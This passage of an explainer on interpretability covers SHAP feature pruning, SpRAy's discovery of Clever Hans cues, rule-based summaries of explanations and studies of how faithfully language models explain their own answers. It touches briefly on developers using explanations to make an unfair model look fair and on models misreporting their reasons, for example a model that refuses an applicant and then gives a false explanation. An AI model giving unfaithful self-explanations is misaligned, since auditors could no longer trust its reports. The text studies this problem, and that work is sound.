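The other three cases also give *x₁* a SHAP value of 0. SHAP attributes the whole difference between (−1, 0) and (+1, 0) to *x₂*, which is the same in both. Anyone who discarded *x₁* because its aggregate was zero could no longer tell these two cases apart.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed their model for this purpose, so their example doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one like it. But the weakness matters when a developer has something to hide. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that earlier researchers used evaluations outside the data to make an unfair model look fair.

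### Shuffling the columns

The repair is to compute the explanations for the invented combinations as well as the real ones:

1. Shuffle the values in each column of the data separately, so that every feature keeps its own distribution but loses its connection to the others.
2. Run SHAP on the shuffled table, using it both for the cases to explain and for the values to fill in.
3. Average the absolute SHAP values of each feature.

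In the small example, about a quarter of the shuffled cases fall in the corners of the table, where the SHAP value of *x₁* is −2 or +2. This raises the aggregate for *x₁* from 0 to 0.5, so the analyst would keep the feature.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero on every combination that shuffling can produce if and only if the model ignores the feature on all of those combinations. The real cases are among them, so the feature is then safe to discard. For aggregates that are small but not zero, suppose that the model has *d* features and its outputs lie between 0 and 1. Let *μ\** be the distribution of the shuffled data. If the aggregate SHAP value of a feature on that distribution is at most ε, there is a function *g* that doesn't use the feature and satisfies

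$$\int \bigl(f(x)-g(x)\bigr)^2\,d\mu^*(x)<d^2\varepsilon$$

They prove a similar result for Kernel SHAP, the approximation most people use, with an extra term for sampling error. This result holds even if Kernel SHAP approximates the exact values poorly.

The bound is demanding in practice. Predicting 0.5 for every case gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so the theorem is useful only when *d*²ε is below that. With ten features, the aggregate has to be below 0.0025. To guarantee a typical error of no more than 0.1, it has to be 0.0001 or less. Bhattacharjee and colleagues aim to make the widespread practice of discarding features with SHAP safer, not to recommend SHAP as a first choice for the task.

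Shuffling also tests the model on inputs that may be impossible. Suppose the lender's model rejects anyone whose credit history exceeds their age. The rule never affects a real applicant, but shuffling age and credit history separately would create many applicants who trigger it. Both features would then seem more important than they are for real decisions, and the analyst might keep a feature she could safely drop.

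The guarantee for small aggregates has the opposite weakness, because it limits only the average error over shuffled cases. If only one shuffled case in a hundred resembles a real applicant, a mean squared error of 0.01 could mean a perfect match on the other 99 and the largest possible error on every real applicant.

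## Can grouped explanations expose a model's strategies, and do the patterns hold on new cases?

The lender's analyst can keep the explanations whole instead of averaging them, and either pick out a few to read or sort them into groups of similar ones. A group may correspond to a strategy, meaning a cue the model relies on for only some cases. It may also be a product of the explainer or of chance, so she has to check it on cases she didn't use to find it.

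### Choosing a few cases to read

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a way of picking cases in the LIME paper and called it submodular pick. The analyst decides how many explanations she has time to read, and the procedure looks for a set *V* of that size that covers as much feature importance as possible:

$$c(V)=\sum_j \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{some } i\in V \text{ has } W_{ij}\neq 0\bigr]\,I_j$$

As before, *W_ij* is LIME's weight for feature *j* in case *i*, and *I_j* is the feature's overall importance. At each step, the procedure adds the case that raises the total most. Each feature counts only once, so the list can't fill up with nearly identical explanations.

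This keeps the analyst from missing a feature, but the analyst can still miss a change in the direction of a feature's effect. In the original loan model, LIME gives weight to both features for Ana, Ben and Carla. Whichever of them the procedure picks first covers both features, so adding Ben after Ana would not improve coverage, even though their loans have opposite effects.

### Sorting relevance maps into groups

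Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which groups the explanations of a whole dataset. Their explainer was layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with a network's score for a class and passes it back through the layers. Each unit divides its relevance *R* among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions *z*:

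$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

At the end every pixel has a number, and the numbers add up to the class score. These numbers form a relevance map of the image. SpRAy then works as follows:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of one class, such as all the photographs of horses.
2. Bring the maps to the same shape and size. Lapuschkin and colleagues reduced each to a grid of 20 by 20 cells and added up the relevance in each cell.
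3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it.
4. Write the links as a matrix *W*, with 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. Put each map's number of links on the diagonal of a second matrix, *D*, and compute the eigenvalues of *L* = *D* − *W*.
5. List the eigenvalues from the smallest up and look for a sudden jump, the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of groups.
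6. Divide the maps into that many groups and have a person look at examples from each.

The eigenvalues count groups because of a property of *L*. Suppose we give every map *a* a number *v_a*, with the squares of all the numbers adding up to 1. Then

$$v^{\top}Lv=\sum_{\text{links }(a,b)}(v_a-v_b)^2$$

and each eigenvalue is the value of this sum for its own eigenvector. The sum is zero only if linked maps always have the same number. If the maps form two groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number at no cost, which produces two eigenvalues of zero.

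If six maps form two groups of three, and each map is linked only to the other two in its group, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups. Real groups are rarely so separate. If we add one link between the groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56, and the jump is still after the second. With many more links between the groups, the jump would disappear, and we could no longer use it to tell how many groups there are.

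### The horse and the source tag

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching his trainer's reactions. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the name for classifiers that get the right answer from an incidental cue. They studied two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes that researchers had used for years. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of a picture and applies a linear model to the summary. The two recognised horses about equally well, scoring 82 and 80 per cent on a standard measure.

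For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy separated four groups of horse photographs. In one group the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another it lay on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two it lay on a source tag, which is text crediting the picture's origin. One of these two groups held upright photographs and the other held wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When the researchers clustered the photographs themselves, or the neural network's relevance maps, they found only one main group. The tag covers too few pixels to affect how similar two photographs look overall, but it dominated the explanations of a classifier that relied on it.

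The researchers already knew about the tag from looking through relevance maps by hand, so this result shows only that SpRAy can recover a known flaw. SpRAy also revealed a pattern that manual inspection of maps from all 20 classes had missed. The neural network accepts only square images, so the researchers had filled in the missing strips by repeating the pixels at the picture's edge, which produced plain blue bands in many aeroplane photographs. SpRAy isolated a small group of these photographs in which the relevance lay on the bands.

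In recordings of a network playing the video game *Breakout*, the relevance maps fell into groups that matched phases of play, such as before and after the ball broke through the wall, so a group doesn't necessarily indicate a flaw in the model.

### Removing the cue

Later researchers tried to stop networks from using such cues. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe and test several of their methods. One family, ClArC (Class Artifact Compensation), starts with images that someone has labelled as containing the cue or not. From these it estimates a direction *v* inside the network along which the two kinds of image differ. The simplest variant then replaces the network's internal representation *a* of every image with

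$$h(a)=(I-vv^{\top})\,a+vv^{\top}z$$

where *v* has length 1, *I* is the identity matrix and *z* is the average representation of images without the cue. The formula leaves everything else in the representation alone but gives every image the same amount of the cue, so the later layers can't use it to tell classes apart. If the cue and the real object overlap in the representation, though, useful information disappears too. A second variant retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to *v*.

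Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation instead alters each image just enough to change the network's answer. An expert then judges whether the object in the picture has changed. If it hasn't, the network responded to something irrelevant, and the altered image goes into the training data with its original label.

Both ClArC variants require someone to know which images contain the cue, so Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could identify these images. They trained networks on five image datasets, four of which had two versions. In one version of each of these four, the cue matched the class for 98 per cent of 1,000 images, leaving only ten images per class that contradicted it.

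| Task | Cue | Versions with usable labels from SpRAy | Accuracy of those labels, worst to best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square in artificial images | Brightness of the background | 2 of 2 | 81.8–100% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark | 1 of 2 | 20.0–99.4% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 0 of 2 | none |
| Cancer in tissue images | Colour tint of the hospital's images | 1 of 2 | 64.5–99.8% |
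| Growth stage of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 1 of 1 | 63.4–96.5% |

Even these results depended heavily on people. Of the four standard clustering algorithms Delzer and Bender tried, only one produced usable groups, and only occasionally. They had to plot the maps as points on a plane in several ways and mark out the groups by hand. They also had to try different layers of the network. A middle layer worked best for the squares, and a layer near the end worked best for most of the others. Delzer and Bender knew what cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't know could have reproduced all of their groups.

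The conditions were harder than in 2019, when the source tag was either present or absent and appeared in a fifth of the horse photographs. In this study, the watermark was in every picture and varied only in opacity, and the groups that mattered were tiny. The task was also different, because an analyst looking for a flaw needs only a few clear examples, whereas a correction method needs labels for many images. The study is therefore good evidence against relying on SpRAy to label a dataset automatically, but weaker evidence about using it to draw someone's attention to a common, distinct cue.

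The next table shows how well the corrections worked on the version of the squares with the 98 per cent match and on the follicles. Each number is an average over four groups (each class with and without the cue), so a network that relies only on the cue scores about 50 per cent.

| Correction | Squares | Follicles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 72.5% |
| Remove the cue's direction, true labels | 78.6% | 76.6% |
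| Remove the cue's direction, SpRAy labels | 76.1% | 78.3% |
| Penalise sensitivity to the cue, true labels | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Penalise sensitivity to the cue, SpRAy labels | 86.8% | 68.8% |
| Add counterfactual images, no cue labels | 94.5% | 83.9% |

For the squares, SpRAy's labels were almost identical to the true ones, yet the penalty method's result differed by seven points, so small differences in the table mean little. On the follicles, the penalty method with SpRAy's labels left the network worse than before. Adding counterfactual images gave the best average in six of the nine dataset versions. However, Bender helped develop that method, and the "expert" in these tests was a second network the researchers trained on unbiased data.

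SpRAy also found groups that nobody had planned. In the tissue images, it picked out a few pictures with a black bar across them, which by chance all belonged to one class. In the photographs of blond and dark-haired people, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender treat these as distractions from the cue they wanted to find. The networks may have used the bar and the background, but the study didn't test this.

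### Covering a dataset with a few local models

Someone still has to interpret SpRAy's groups. *ExplainReduce* looks instead for a few local explanations that can stand in for the whole model. It requires explanations that make predictions, such as the linear formulas that LIME fits. The procedure applies every explanation to every case, including the cases it wasn't made for, and records the error. If *L_ij* is the error of explanation *i* on case *j*, and ε is the largest error the analyst will accept, the coverage of a set *S* of explanations is the share of the *n* cases that at least one of them predicts well enough:

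$$C(S,\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\,\Bigl|\bigl\{j:\min_{i\in S}L_{ij}\le\varepsilon\bigr\}\Bigr|$$

The analyst chooses the number of explanations, and the procedure adds them one at a time, always taking the one that raises coverage most. This method reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage, and in the experiments it came much closer to the best. Other versions minimise the average error or balance error against coverage.

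The researchers tested the procedure on twelve datasets. On the ones they show in detail, as few as five explanations predicted the model's outputs for new cases about as well as a full set of 500, and sometimes better, so most of the 500 were redundant. The five also predicted better than five chosen at random. In one test on simulated particle collisions, four explanations were enough to describe how a random forest told two kinds of particle jet apart. These explanations agreed with physical theory, for instance that wider jets are more likely to come from gluons.

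On the Adult census data, a single linear formula for the whole dataset had a lower average error on new cases than even the full set of local explanations. But the formula was within the accepted error for only about 60 per cent of the training cases, so the local explanations still covered more people. New cases also have no explanations of their own. The researchers gave each one the explanation of the most similar training case, a choice that depends on how one measures similarity.

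The loan model shows how far we can trust such a summary. We can turn each applicant's gradient into a formula by adding the constant that makes it reproduce that applicant's score. The table shows the results of applying three of these formulas to all four groups.

| Formula from | No history, no loan (true score 20) | No history, loan (60) | Ten years, no loan (90) | Ten years, loan (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
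| Ana: 20 − 10*h* + 40*l* | 20 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Ben: 100 − 10*h* − 40*l* | 100 | 60 | 90 | 50 |
| Carla: 20 + 70*h* + 40*l* | 20 | 60 | 90 | 130 |

Each formula is right for three groups, and any two cover all four. If the procedure picks Ana's and Ben's, the analyst sees that a loan can help or hurt. But Ana's and Carla's do equally well, and in both of them a loan adds 40 points. Ben would then get Ana's formula, which predicts his score perfectly but implies that he would score 10 without his loan, when he would actually score 90.

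More varied data would help. An applicant with ten years of history and a half-size loan scores 70, while Ana's formula gives 30 and Carla's gives 110, so the two formulas would no longer cover every applicant. But a formula that predicts the right output for a case can still be wrong about what would happen if a feature changed.

### Writing an impression down as a rule

Most people who read a handful of explanations come away with an impression, such as "the model relies on positive words and ignores words like *the*". Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, propose writing such impressions as rules that data can refute. A rule has two parts. The first states which words it applies to, and the second gives a range in which their attributions should fall. If *u* is one word in one text, *e(u)* its attribution, *A* the set of words the rule applies to and *B(u)* the claimed range, then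 three numbers describe the rule:

$$\text{coverage}=\Pr(u\in A),\qquad \text{validity}=\Pr\bigl(e(u)\in B(u)\mid u\in A\bigr)$$

$$\text{sharpness}=1-\Pr\bigl(E\in B(u)\mid u\in A\bigr)$$

*E* is the attribution of a random word from the whole collection. The full definition includes a small correction for very common values. Sharpness is necessary because a rule that allows every value would always be valid.

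In one example, a sentiment classifier correctly labels a film review as positive, and SHAP gives the word "memorable" an attribution of 0.479, the highest in the sentence. A reader might conclude that strongly positive words contribute strongly to a positive verdict. Expressed as a rule, this means that every word more positive than "memorable", according to the dataset's sentiment scores, has an attribution between 0.479 and 1. The rule covers 1.6 per cent of words.

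| Claimed range | Validity | Random words in that range | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.479 to 1 | 3.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| −0.01 to 1 | 90.4% | 71.4% | 28.6% |

The strict rule is almost always wrong. Very positive words are about 15 times as likely as random words to have such high attributions, but this happens far less often than the single review suggested. The loose rule is usually right, but only because its range includes most words of any kind. It shows little more than that positive words rarely count against a positive verdict.

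The claim about words like "the" and "of" held up better but still failed, because only 64 per cent of them had an attribution between −0.05 and 0.05. To include 90 per cent, Zhou and colleagues had to widen the range to between −0.07 and 0.12 on average. Mildly positive and mildly negative words often had attributions of the opposite sign. The model treated strongly negative adjectives most predictably. A rule predicting attributions of −0.06 or lower for them was 92 per cent valid, with a sharpness of about 84 per cent.

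Zhou and colleagues also simulated people generalising from 1, 10 or 30 explanations. Rules from a single explanation were unreliable. With ten, only one of their methods for turning explanations into rules exceeded 80 per cent validity, and only for common function words in a random sample. Submodular pick covered a wider variety of words than random selection, but the resulting rules were generally less valid because common words appeared too rarely among the chosen cases.

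A set of rules can also fit the explanations it came from and fail elsewhere. When Zhou and colleagues gave every word in 30 reviews its own range, they got more than 500 rules, which were correct for those reviews by construction. On new reviews, the rules' validity was much lower, and they covered less than 60 per cent of the words. The researchers then spent about three hours writing nine broader rules by hand, using 300 reviews. These covered every word and carried over well, with a validity of 90.7 per cent on the original reviews and 89.4 per cent on 1,910 new ones. However, random attributions would have fallen within the claimed ranges about 74 per cent of the time, so the rules explained only a modest part of the variation.

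The results were similar for a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing, which the researchers explained with LIME. When a word appeared in both questions, its two attributions usually differed by no more than 0.07 if the model judged the questions to be different, and by no more than 0.18 if it judged them to be the same. Eleven handwritten rules had a validity of 90.3 per cent on the 500 examples used to write them and 90.0 per cent on about 40,000 others. The validity of more than 2,000 automatic rules, one for each word, fell from 90.8 to 84.4 per cent.

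### Patterns in explanations and regularities in the model

An ExSum rule that holds on new reviews establishes a pattern in the explanations, but doesn't by itself establish a regularity, which is a relation between inputs and the model's predictions. For the explainer that gives everyone −1 for history and +2 for the loan, two rules stating those values would have 100 per cent coverage, validity and sharpness. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and assume that someone else has checked the explanations for faithfulness.

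Even a reputable explainer can introduce patterns through its method. SHAP's attributions for words like "the" tended to be positive. Zhou and colleagues think this happened because SHAP hides words to measure their contribution, which leaves ungrammatical sentences, and the model rated those more negatively. If so, the pattern correctly describes how the model responds to ungrammatical sentences, but it doesn't mean that a review that uses "the" more often will get a more positive rating.

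To find out whether a pattern reflects a regularity, the analyst can change the feature and watch the predictions. She first writes down which cases the claim covers and in which direction the prediction should move. She then takes cases that she didn't use to find the pattern, changes only that feature, and records the effect:

$$\Delta(x)=f(x\text{ with the feature changed})-f(x)$$

The share of cases in which Δ has the predicted sign measures how generally the claim holds, and the size of Δ shows whether the effect is large enough to matter.

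Suppose the analyst's sample only has explanations for newcomers and people with eight or more years of credit history. She notices that loans help the first group and hurt the second, and guesses that loans help everyone with less than eight years. She then takes new applicants whose histories are spread evenly between zero and eight years and adds a full-size loan to applications that have none. This changes the score by 40 − 80*h* points, which is positive only for histories shorter than five years. Her rule is right for 62.5 per cent of these applicants. She learns that the effect does reverse, but at five years rather than eight.

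Lapuschkin and colleagues ran tests of this kind on both of their discoveries. When they removed the source tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added a tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled it a horse. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network, so the edit probably hadn't just spoiled the picture. These demonstrations used individual images, so they don't show how often the tag would decide the outcome.

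The aeroplane test covered far more images. If the network had learned to associate plain borders with aeroplanes, borders with more detail should lower its aeroplane score. The researchers replaced the repeated edge pixels with mirrored image content, random colours, random noise or sky blue, or cropped the picture instead. On average, every change lowered the scores of real aeroplane photographs. Noise lowered them most and sky blue least.

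That alone would not be convincing, since a network might give any picture with a noise border a lower score. Stronger evidence comes from photographs without aeroplanes. Sky-blue borders raised their aeroplane scores, as the claim predicts, and noise lowered them. The relevance maps had also suggested that the top and bottom borders mattered more than the sides. Consistent with this, changing the borders of about 3,800 wide photographs, which have padding at the top and bottom, had a larger effect than changing those of about 900 upright ones. Lapuschkin and colleagues add that the network could usually recognise aeroplanes without this cue, so the border influenced its scores but was not its main evidence.

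It is easier to compare cases with and without a feature than to edit the feature in or out, but the comparison can mislead. Both classifiers recognised horses more often in photographs with hurdles. The relevance maps highlighted the hurdles for the Fisher vector classifier, but the horse for the neural network. The researchers concluded that, for the neural network, hurdles coincided with a favourable pose, since photographers tend to catch a jumping horse from the front. This is plausible, but it again relies on the relevance maps. Erasing the hurdles and leaving the jumping horse would be a more direct test.

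Changing one feature, like shuffling columns, can create inputs that never occur. Someone can change a tag or border without touching the rest of the picture, but changing only a face's apparent gender is much harder. SpRAy also produced no usable groups for the gender cue.

The same distinction applies to circuits in language models. A circuit is a set of internal components that together produce some behaviour. A circuit traced on a single prompt is a local explanation. If it shows how a model named the capital of one country, the claim that the model generally finds capitals this way is a generalisation from one case. To test that claim, a researcher could list the components in advance, write differently worded prompts about other countries, and check whether the same components contribute. She could then disable them and see whether the model gets these capitals wrong but still answers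 unrelated questions correctly. She could also trace the circuit from scratch on a fresh sample of prompts. If that produced mostly different components, the first circuit would be a better explanation of the original prompt than of how the model finds capitals in general.

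## Do language models explain themselves consistently from one answer to the next?

A language model gives a self-explanation when it explains its own answer, whereas LIME and SHAP are procedures that someone applies to a model from outside.

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, using probabilities they compute. Running the model again on Carla's file can therefore change the explanation, the answer, or both. In the earlier tests of rerun stability, the prediction stayed the same and only the explainer varied.

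### Separating the two kinds of variation

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, 100 times which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose a 26-year-old woman 74 per cent of the time and a 54-year-old man otherwise. Its explanations mentioned the candidates' traits or skills 85 per cent of the time and their ages 62 per cent. A model that picks a different candidate ought to give different reasons, so these percentages don't show how unstable the explanations are.

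Suppose a language model reads Carla's file ten times. It refuses her eight times, citing her missing credit history six times and the fact that she has never had a loan twice. It approves her twice, citing her steady job both times. Two randomly chosen runs give the same answer 64 per cent of the time, and two randomly chosen refusals cite the same reason 57 per cent of the time. If we compare all ten explanations regardless of the answer, two randomly chosen ones cite the same reason 38 per cent of the time, but much of that apparent instability comes from changes in the answer.

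A researcher can measure the variation in explanations alone by fixing the answer and asking the model to explain it several times. This doesn't work if the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the reasoning helps determine the answer.

Stable reasons can still be false, as with the explainer that gave everyone the same two numbers.

### Predicting the next answer

Language models rarely explain two answers in exactly the same words, so an auditor can't rely on finding cases with identical explanations. Researchers instead test counterfactual simulatability, which is whether an explanation of one answer helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. This test is similar to sufficiency, except that the observer has to work out what the explanation implies for a new case.

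Suppose the language model refuses Carla and writes that she has no credit history. Ana has none either, so an observer would predict that the model will refuse her too. If the model approves Ana, the explanation has misled the observer. An explanation that mentioned both the missing history and the missing loan would have been consistent with Ana's approval.

An observer may also predict well without any explanation, since similar cases often get the same answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure the improvement over an observer who sees only the original question, its answer and the new question. They divide it by the largest improvement possible:

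$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain, and Acc is the share of correct predictions with or without the explanation. If an observer predicts 80 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 85 with them, the gain is 5 out of a possible 20, or 25 per cent. A rise from 60 to 70 is also a gain of 25 per cent. If the explanations lower the number from 80 to 76, the gain is −20 per cent.

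An explanation that serves only as a crude code for the model's answer, such as one that just means "refused", gets no credit on this test because the observer already knows the original answer in both conditions.

Mayne and colleagues turned seven datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, or which group of pedestrians a car should spare. They paired each question with a related one from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, which avoided the need to invent cases that might be unrealistic. They used 1,000 pairs per dataset. Eighteen models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families answered the questions and explained their answers, and five language models acted as observers.

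On average, explanations from every model raised the observers' accuracy, with increases of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalised gains of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. For the best models, the explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors. The gain varied as much by subject as by model, averaging 42.8 per cent on diabetes but only 6.0 per cent on the moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations produced no measurable gain or made the observers' predictions worse.

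Gains rose steadily with model size across the six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise in the Gemma 3 family. Among the proprietary models there was no clear trend, and more reasoning before the answer helped little. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly, but that size matters little above a modest level of ability.

The average also includes some bad failures. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in 15.1 per cent of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 5.8 to 8.8 per cent for the proprietary models they list. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. But when the men and women swapped places, it swerved into the men.

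That reversal looks like a hidden preference, but it could also be chance, because each model answered each question only once. Across the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant features, and were not concealing social bias.

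### How much of the gap is randomness?

Even a perfect explanation can't always predict a model's answer if the answer varies randomly between runs. If a model approves an application in eight runs out of ten, the best possible guess is right 80 per cent of the time. To measure this limit, Mayne and colleagues had two models answer all the related questions many times and calculated how often predicting the most common answer to each question would be right.

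For Qwen3-32B, this observer reaches a gain of 77.8 per cent, compared with a measured 35.6. Random answers account for about 22 points of the shortfall from a perfect score, and the other 42 come from the explanations or from how the observers interpreted them. For Gemma 3 27B, this observer reaches 91.0 per cent and the measured gain is 34.9, so randomness accounts for only 9 points. A better observer might achieve a higher gain from the same explanations, since none of the five observers was among the most capable models available.

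### Does it matter who writes the explanation?

A sensible explanation might help an observer even if a different model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They did this for the top three models in each family and chose observers from outside both models' families.

| Family that answered | Gain with its own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
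|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanation was better in every family, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. A model that reasons before answering can draw on that reasoning when it explains, but the Gemma models don't reason first and still had a small advantage.

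The advantage is nonetheless a small part of the total gain, since between 88 and 95 per cent of that gain remained when a different model wrote the explanation. The observers therefore learned mostly reasons that any capable model would give for the answer, such as high blood sugar for a diagnosis of diabetes. Such reasons work well for prediction when models rely on much the same evidence, but they would fail for a model with an unusual habit, which is when an auditor most needs a faithful explanation.

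The questions were also ordinary and gave the models no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results apply to a model that tries to hide what it is doing, and they caution that an average gives no guarantee about the worst case.

### Explaining by changing the input

A model can also explain itself by editing the question until its own answer would change. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested this on film reviews and on pairs of sentences where the task is to judge whether one follows from the other. The model first classified a text, then rewrote it as little as possible to get a different label, and finally classified the new version. The faithfulness score is the share of rewrites that did change the label:

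$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x_i')\neq f(x_i)\bigr]$$

Here *x′* is the rewritten text. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured plausibility, the fraction of edits that fell within passages human annotators had marked as evidence for the original label. If a model changes five words and four of them are in marked passages, it scores 0.8.

The ten models tested came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and ranged from about one billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Larger models did better on both measures. Size had a correlation of 0.87 with the share of successful rewrites and 0.78 with the overlap with human evidence. The share of successful rewrites rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models' rewrites stayed as close to the original text as those of smaller models, so their higher success rate didn't come from changing more of the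 text.

Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that more faithful self-explanations are also closer to human reasons. This is true across models of different sizes, but the more human-looking of two explanations from one model isn't necessarily the more faithful. When the researchers asked each model to name the key evidence first and then edit it, the edits overlapped more with human evidence but were less faithful, because they changed the model's answer less often. Keeping the prediction and the rewrite in one conversation gave the most faithful results in 12 of 20 comparisons.

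A successful rewrite can also reverse the label without revealing which words led to the original one. For example, adding "this film is terrible" to a favourable review would probably reverse its label without showing what had made it favourable. Some labels may change between runs even if nobody edits the text, so the score is most informative when the model's answers to the unedited text are stable.

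### Training the explanation to rely on the same words

If explanations and answers don't match, developers can train the model until they do. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, rewarded explanations that depend on the same words in the question as the answer does. For each multiple-choice question, they proceeded as follows:

1. The model answers, and LIME estimates how much each word in the question contributed to the probability of that answer.
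2. The model writes five explanations of this fixed answer, and LIME estimates how much each word in the question contributed to the probability of each explanation.
3. The researchers rank the words by their contribution to the answer and to each explanation, and compare the rankings.
4. They train the model to favour the explanation whose ranking matches best over the one whose ranking matches worst.

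The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation. If *d_i* is the difference between the two ranks of word *i*, and there are *m* words, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

when there are no ties. With three words ranked 1, 2, 3 for the answer and 1, 3, 2 for the explanation, ρ is 0.5.

This design keeps the answer fixed to isolate the variation in explanations, which was large. On one set of commonsense questions, the average correlation for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.05 for the worst of the five explanations and 0.32 for the best. Matching was no better for correct answers than for wrong ones.

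The next table shows the average correlation before and after training, measured with LIME. In the middle column, the original model still gives the answers, and the trained model gives only the explanations.

| Model and questions | Original model answers and explains | Original answers, trained explains | Trained model answers and explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, commonsense | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
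| Llama 3.2 3B, commonsense | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.247 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, easy science | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.149 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, easy science | 0.207 | 0.215 | 0.232 |

For the larger model, nearly all the improvement came from the explanations moving towards the original answers. For the smaller one, most of it appeared only when the trained model also gave the answers, so the words that influenced the answers must have changed too, although accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 per cent. Admoni and colleagues report some relative gains of more than 90 per cent, but from scores near zero. For example, the score for the worst explanations of the science questions rose from −0.019 to 0.018.

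The improvement carried over to other question sets but mostly not to other explainers. A model trained on LIME's attributions improved little when the researchers measured it with integrated gradients or Kernel SHAP. The same explanation out of the five scored best under both LIME and integrated gradients only about 20 per cent of the time, which is no more often than by chance. The training therefore improved the match as measured by one explainer, and the disagreement between explainers described earlier affects it too.

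Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, object to using SHAP for such comparisons because it queries the model on broken sentences. They instead changed a few words in the question and restored the model's original internal states one at a time, to see which restored the original answer and which restored the explanation. The patterns for the answer and the explanation were more similar in Gemma 2 models trained to follow instructions than in those without that training. On a commonsense test, the similarity was 0.39 for the 9-billion-parameter model with the training and 0.18 for the one without it.

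Neither method checks the content of the explanation. A language model could refuse Carla because of her missing history and then write that the missing history had helped her. The same words in her file would have influenced both outputs, so the match could be excellent even though the explanation was false.

### Training the explanation to predict the behaviour

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, reward agreement in content. They ask a model a general question *x_meta*, such as how it handles requests that encourage discrimination, and separately give it a particular request *x* of that kind. The explanation *y_meta* and the response *y* come from different conversations, so the model can't copy one from the other. A function φ scores how well they agree, and training maximises the expected score:

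$$E_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x),\;y_{\text{meta}}\sim p(\cdot\mid x_{\text{meta}})}\bigl[\phi(y_{\text{meta}},y)\bigr]$$

Two kinds of training can raise consistency. Explanation training changes the model's descriptions of itself while leaving its behaviour roughly the same, and behaviour training brings its behaviour closer to those descriptions.

In the first experiment, a model learned to produce sequences of heads and tails for 100 imaginary named coins. Each coin had its own chance of heads, and the right explanation was that number. For half of the coins, the model also learned to state the number. For 40 others, only explanation training taught it to do so, by rewarding stated numbers that made the model's own sequences likely. For example, if a sequence has seven heads in ten flips, stating 0.7 gets a higher reward than stating 0.5.

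The researchers measured agreement by R², which is 1 when the stated chances equal the observed frequencies and negative when they do worse than always stating the average. R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65 for the 40 coins used in this training. For the ten coins left out, it reached 0.64, about the same as for a model that had learned the true chances of the 40 directly. The model had evidently improved at reporting its own frequencies in general, at least for coins.

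The second experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and rules about harmful requests. Whether a response follows a rule can't be scored exactly, so a panel of language-model judges with different ethical outlooks decided. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then used the stated rules to predict Llama's responses to 400 borderline requests. Gemini also wrote new requests that Llama should refuse if its stated rules were accurate.

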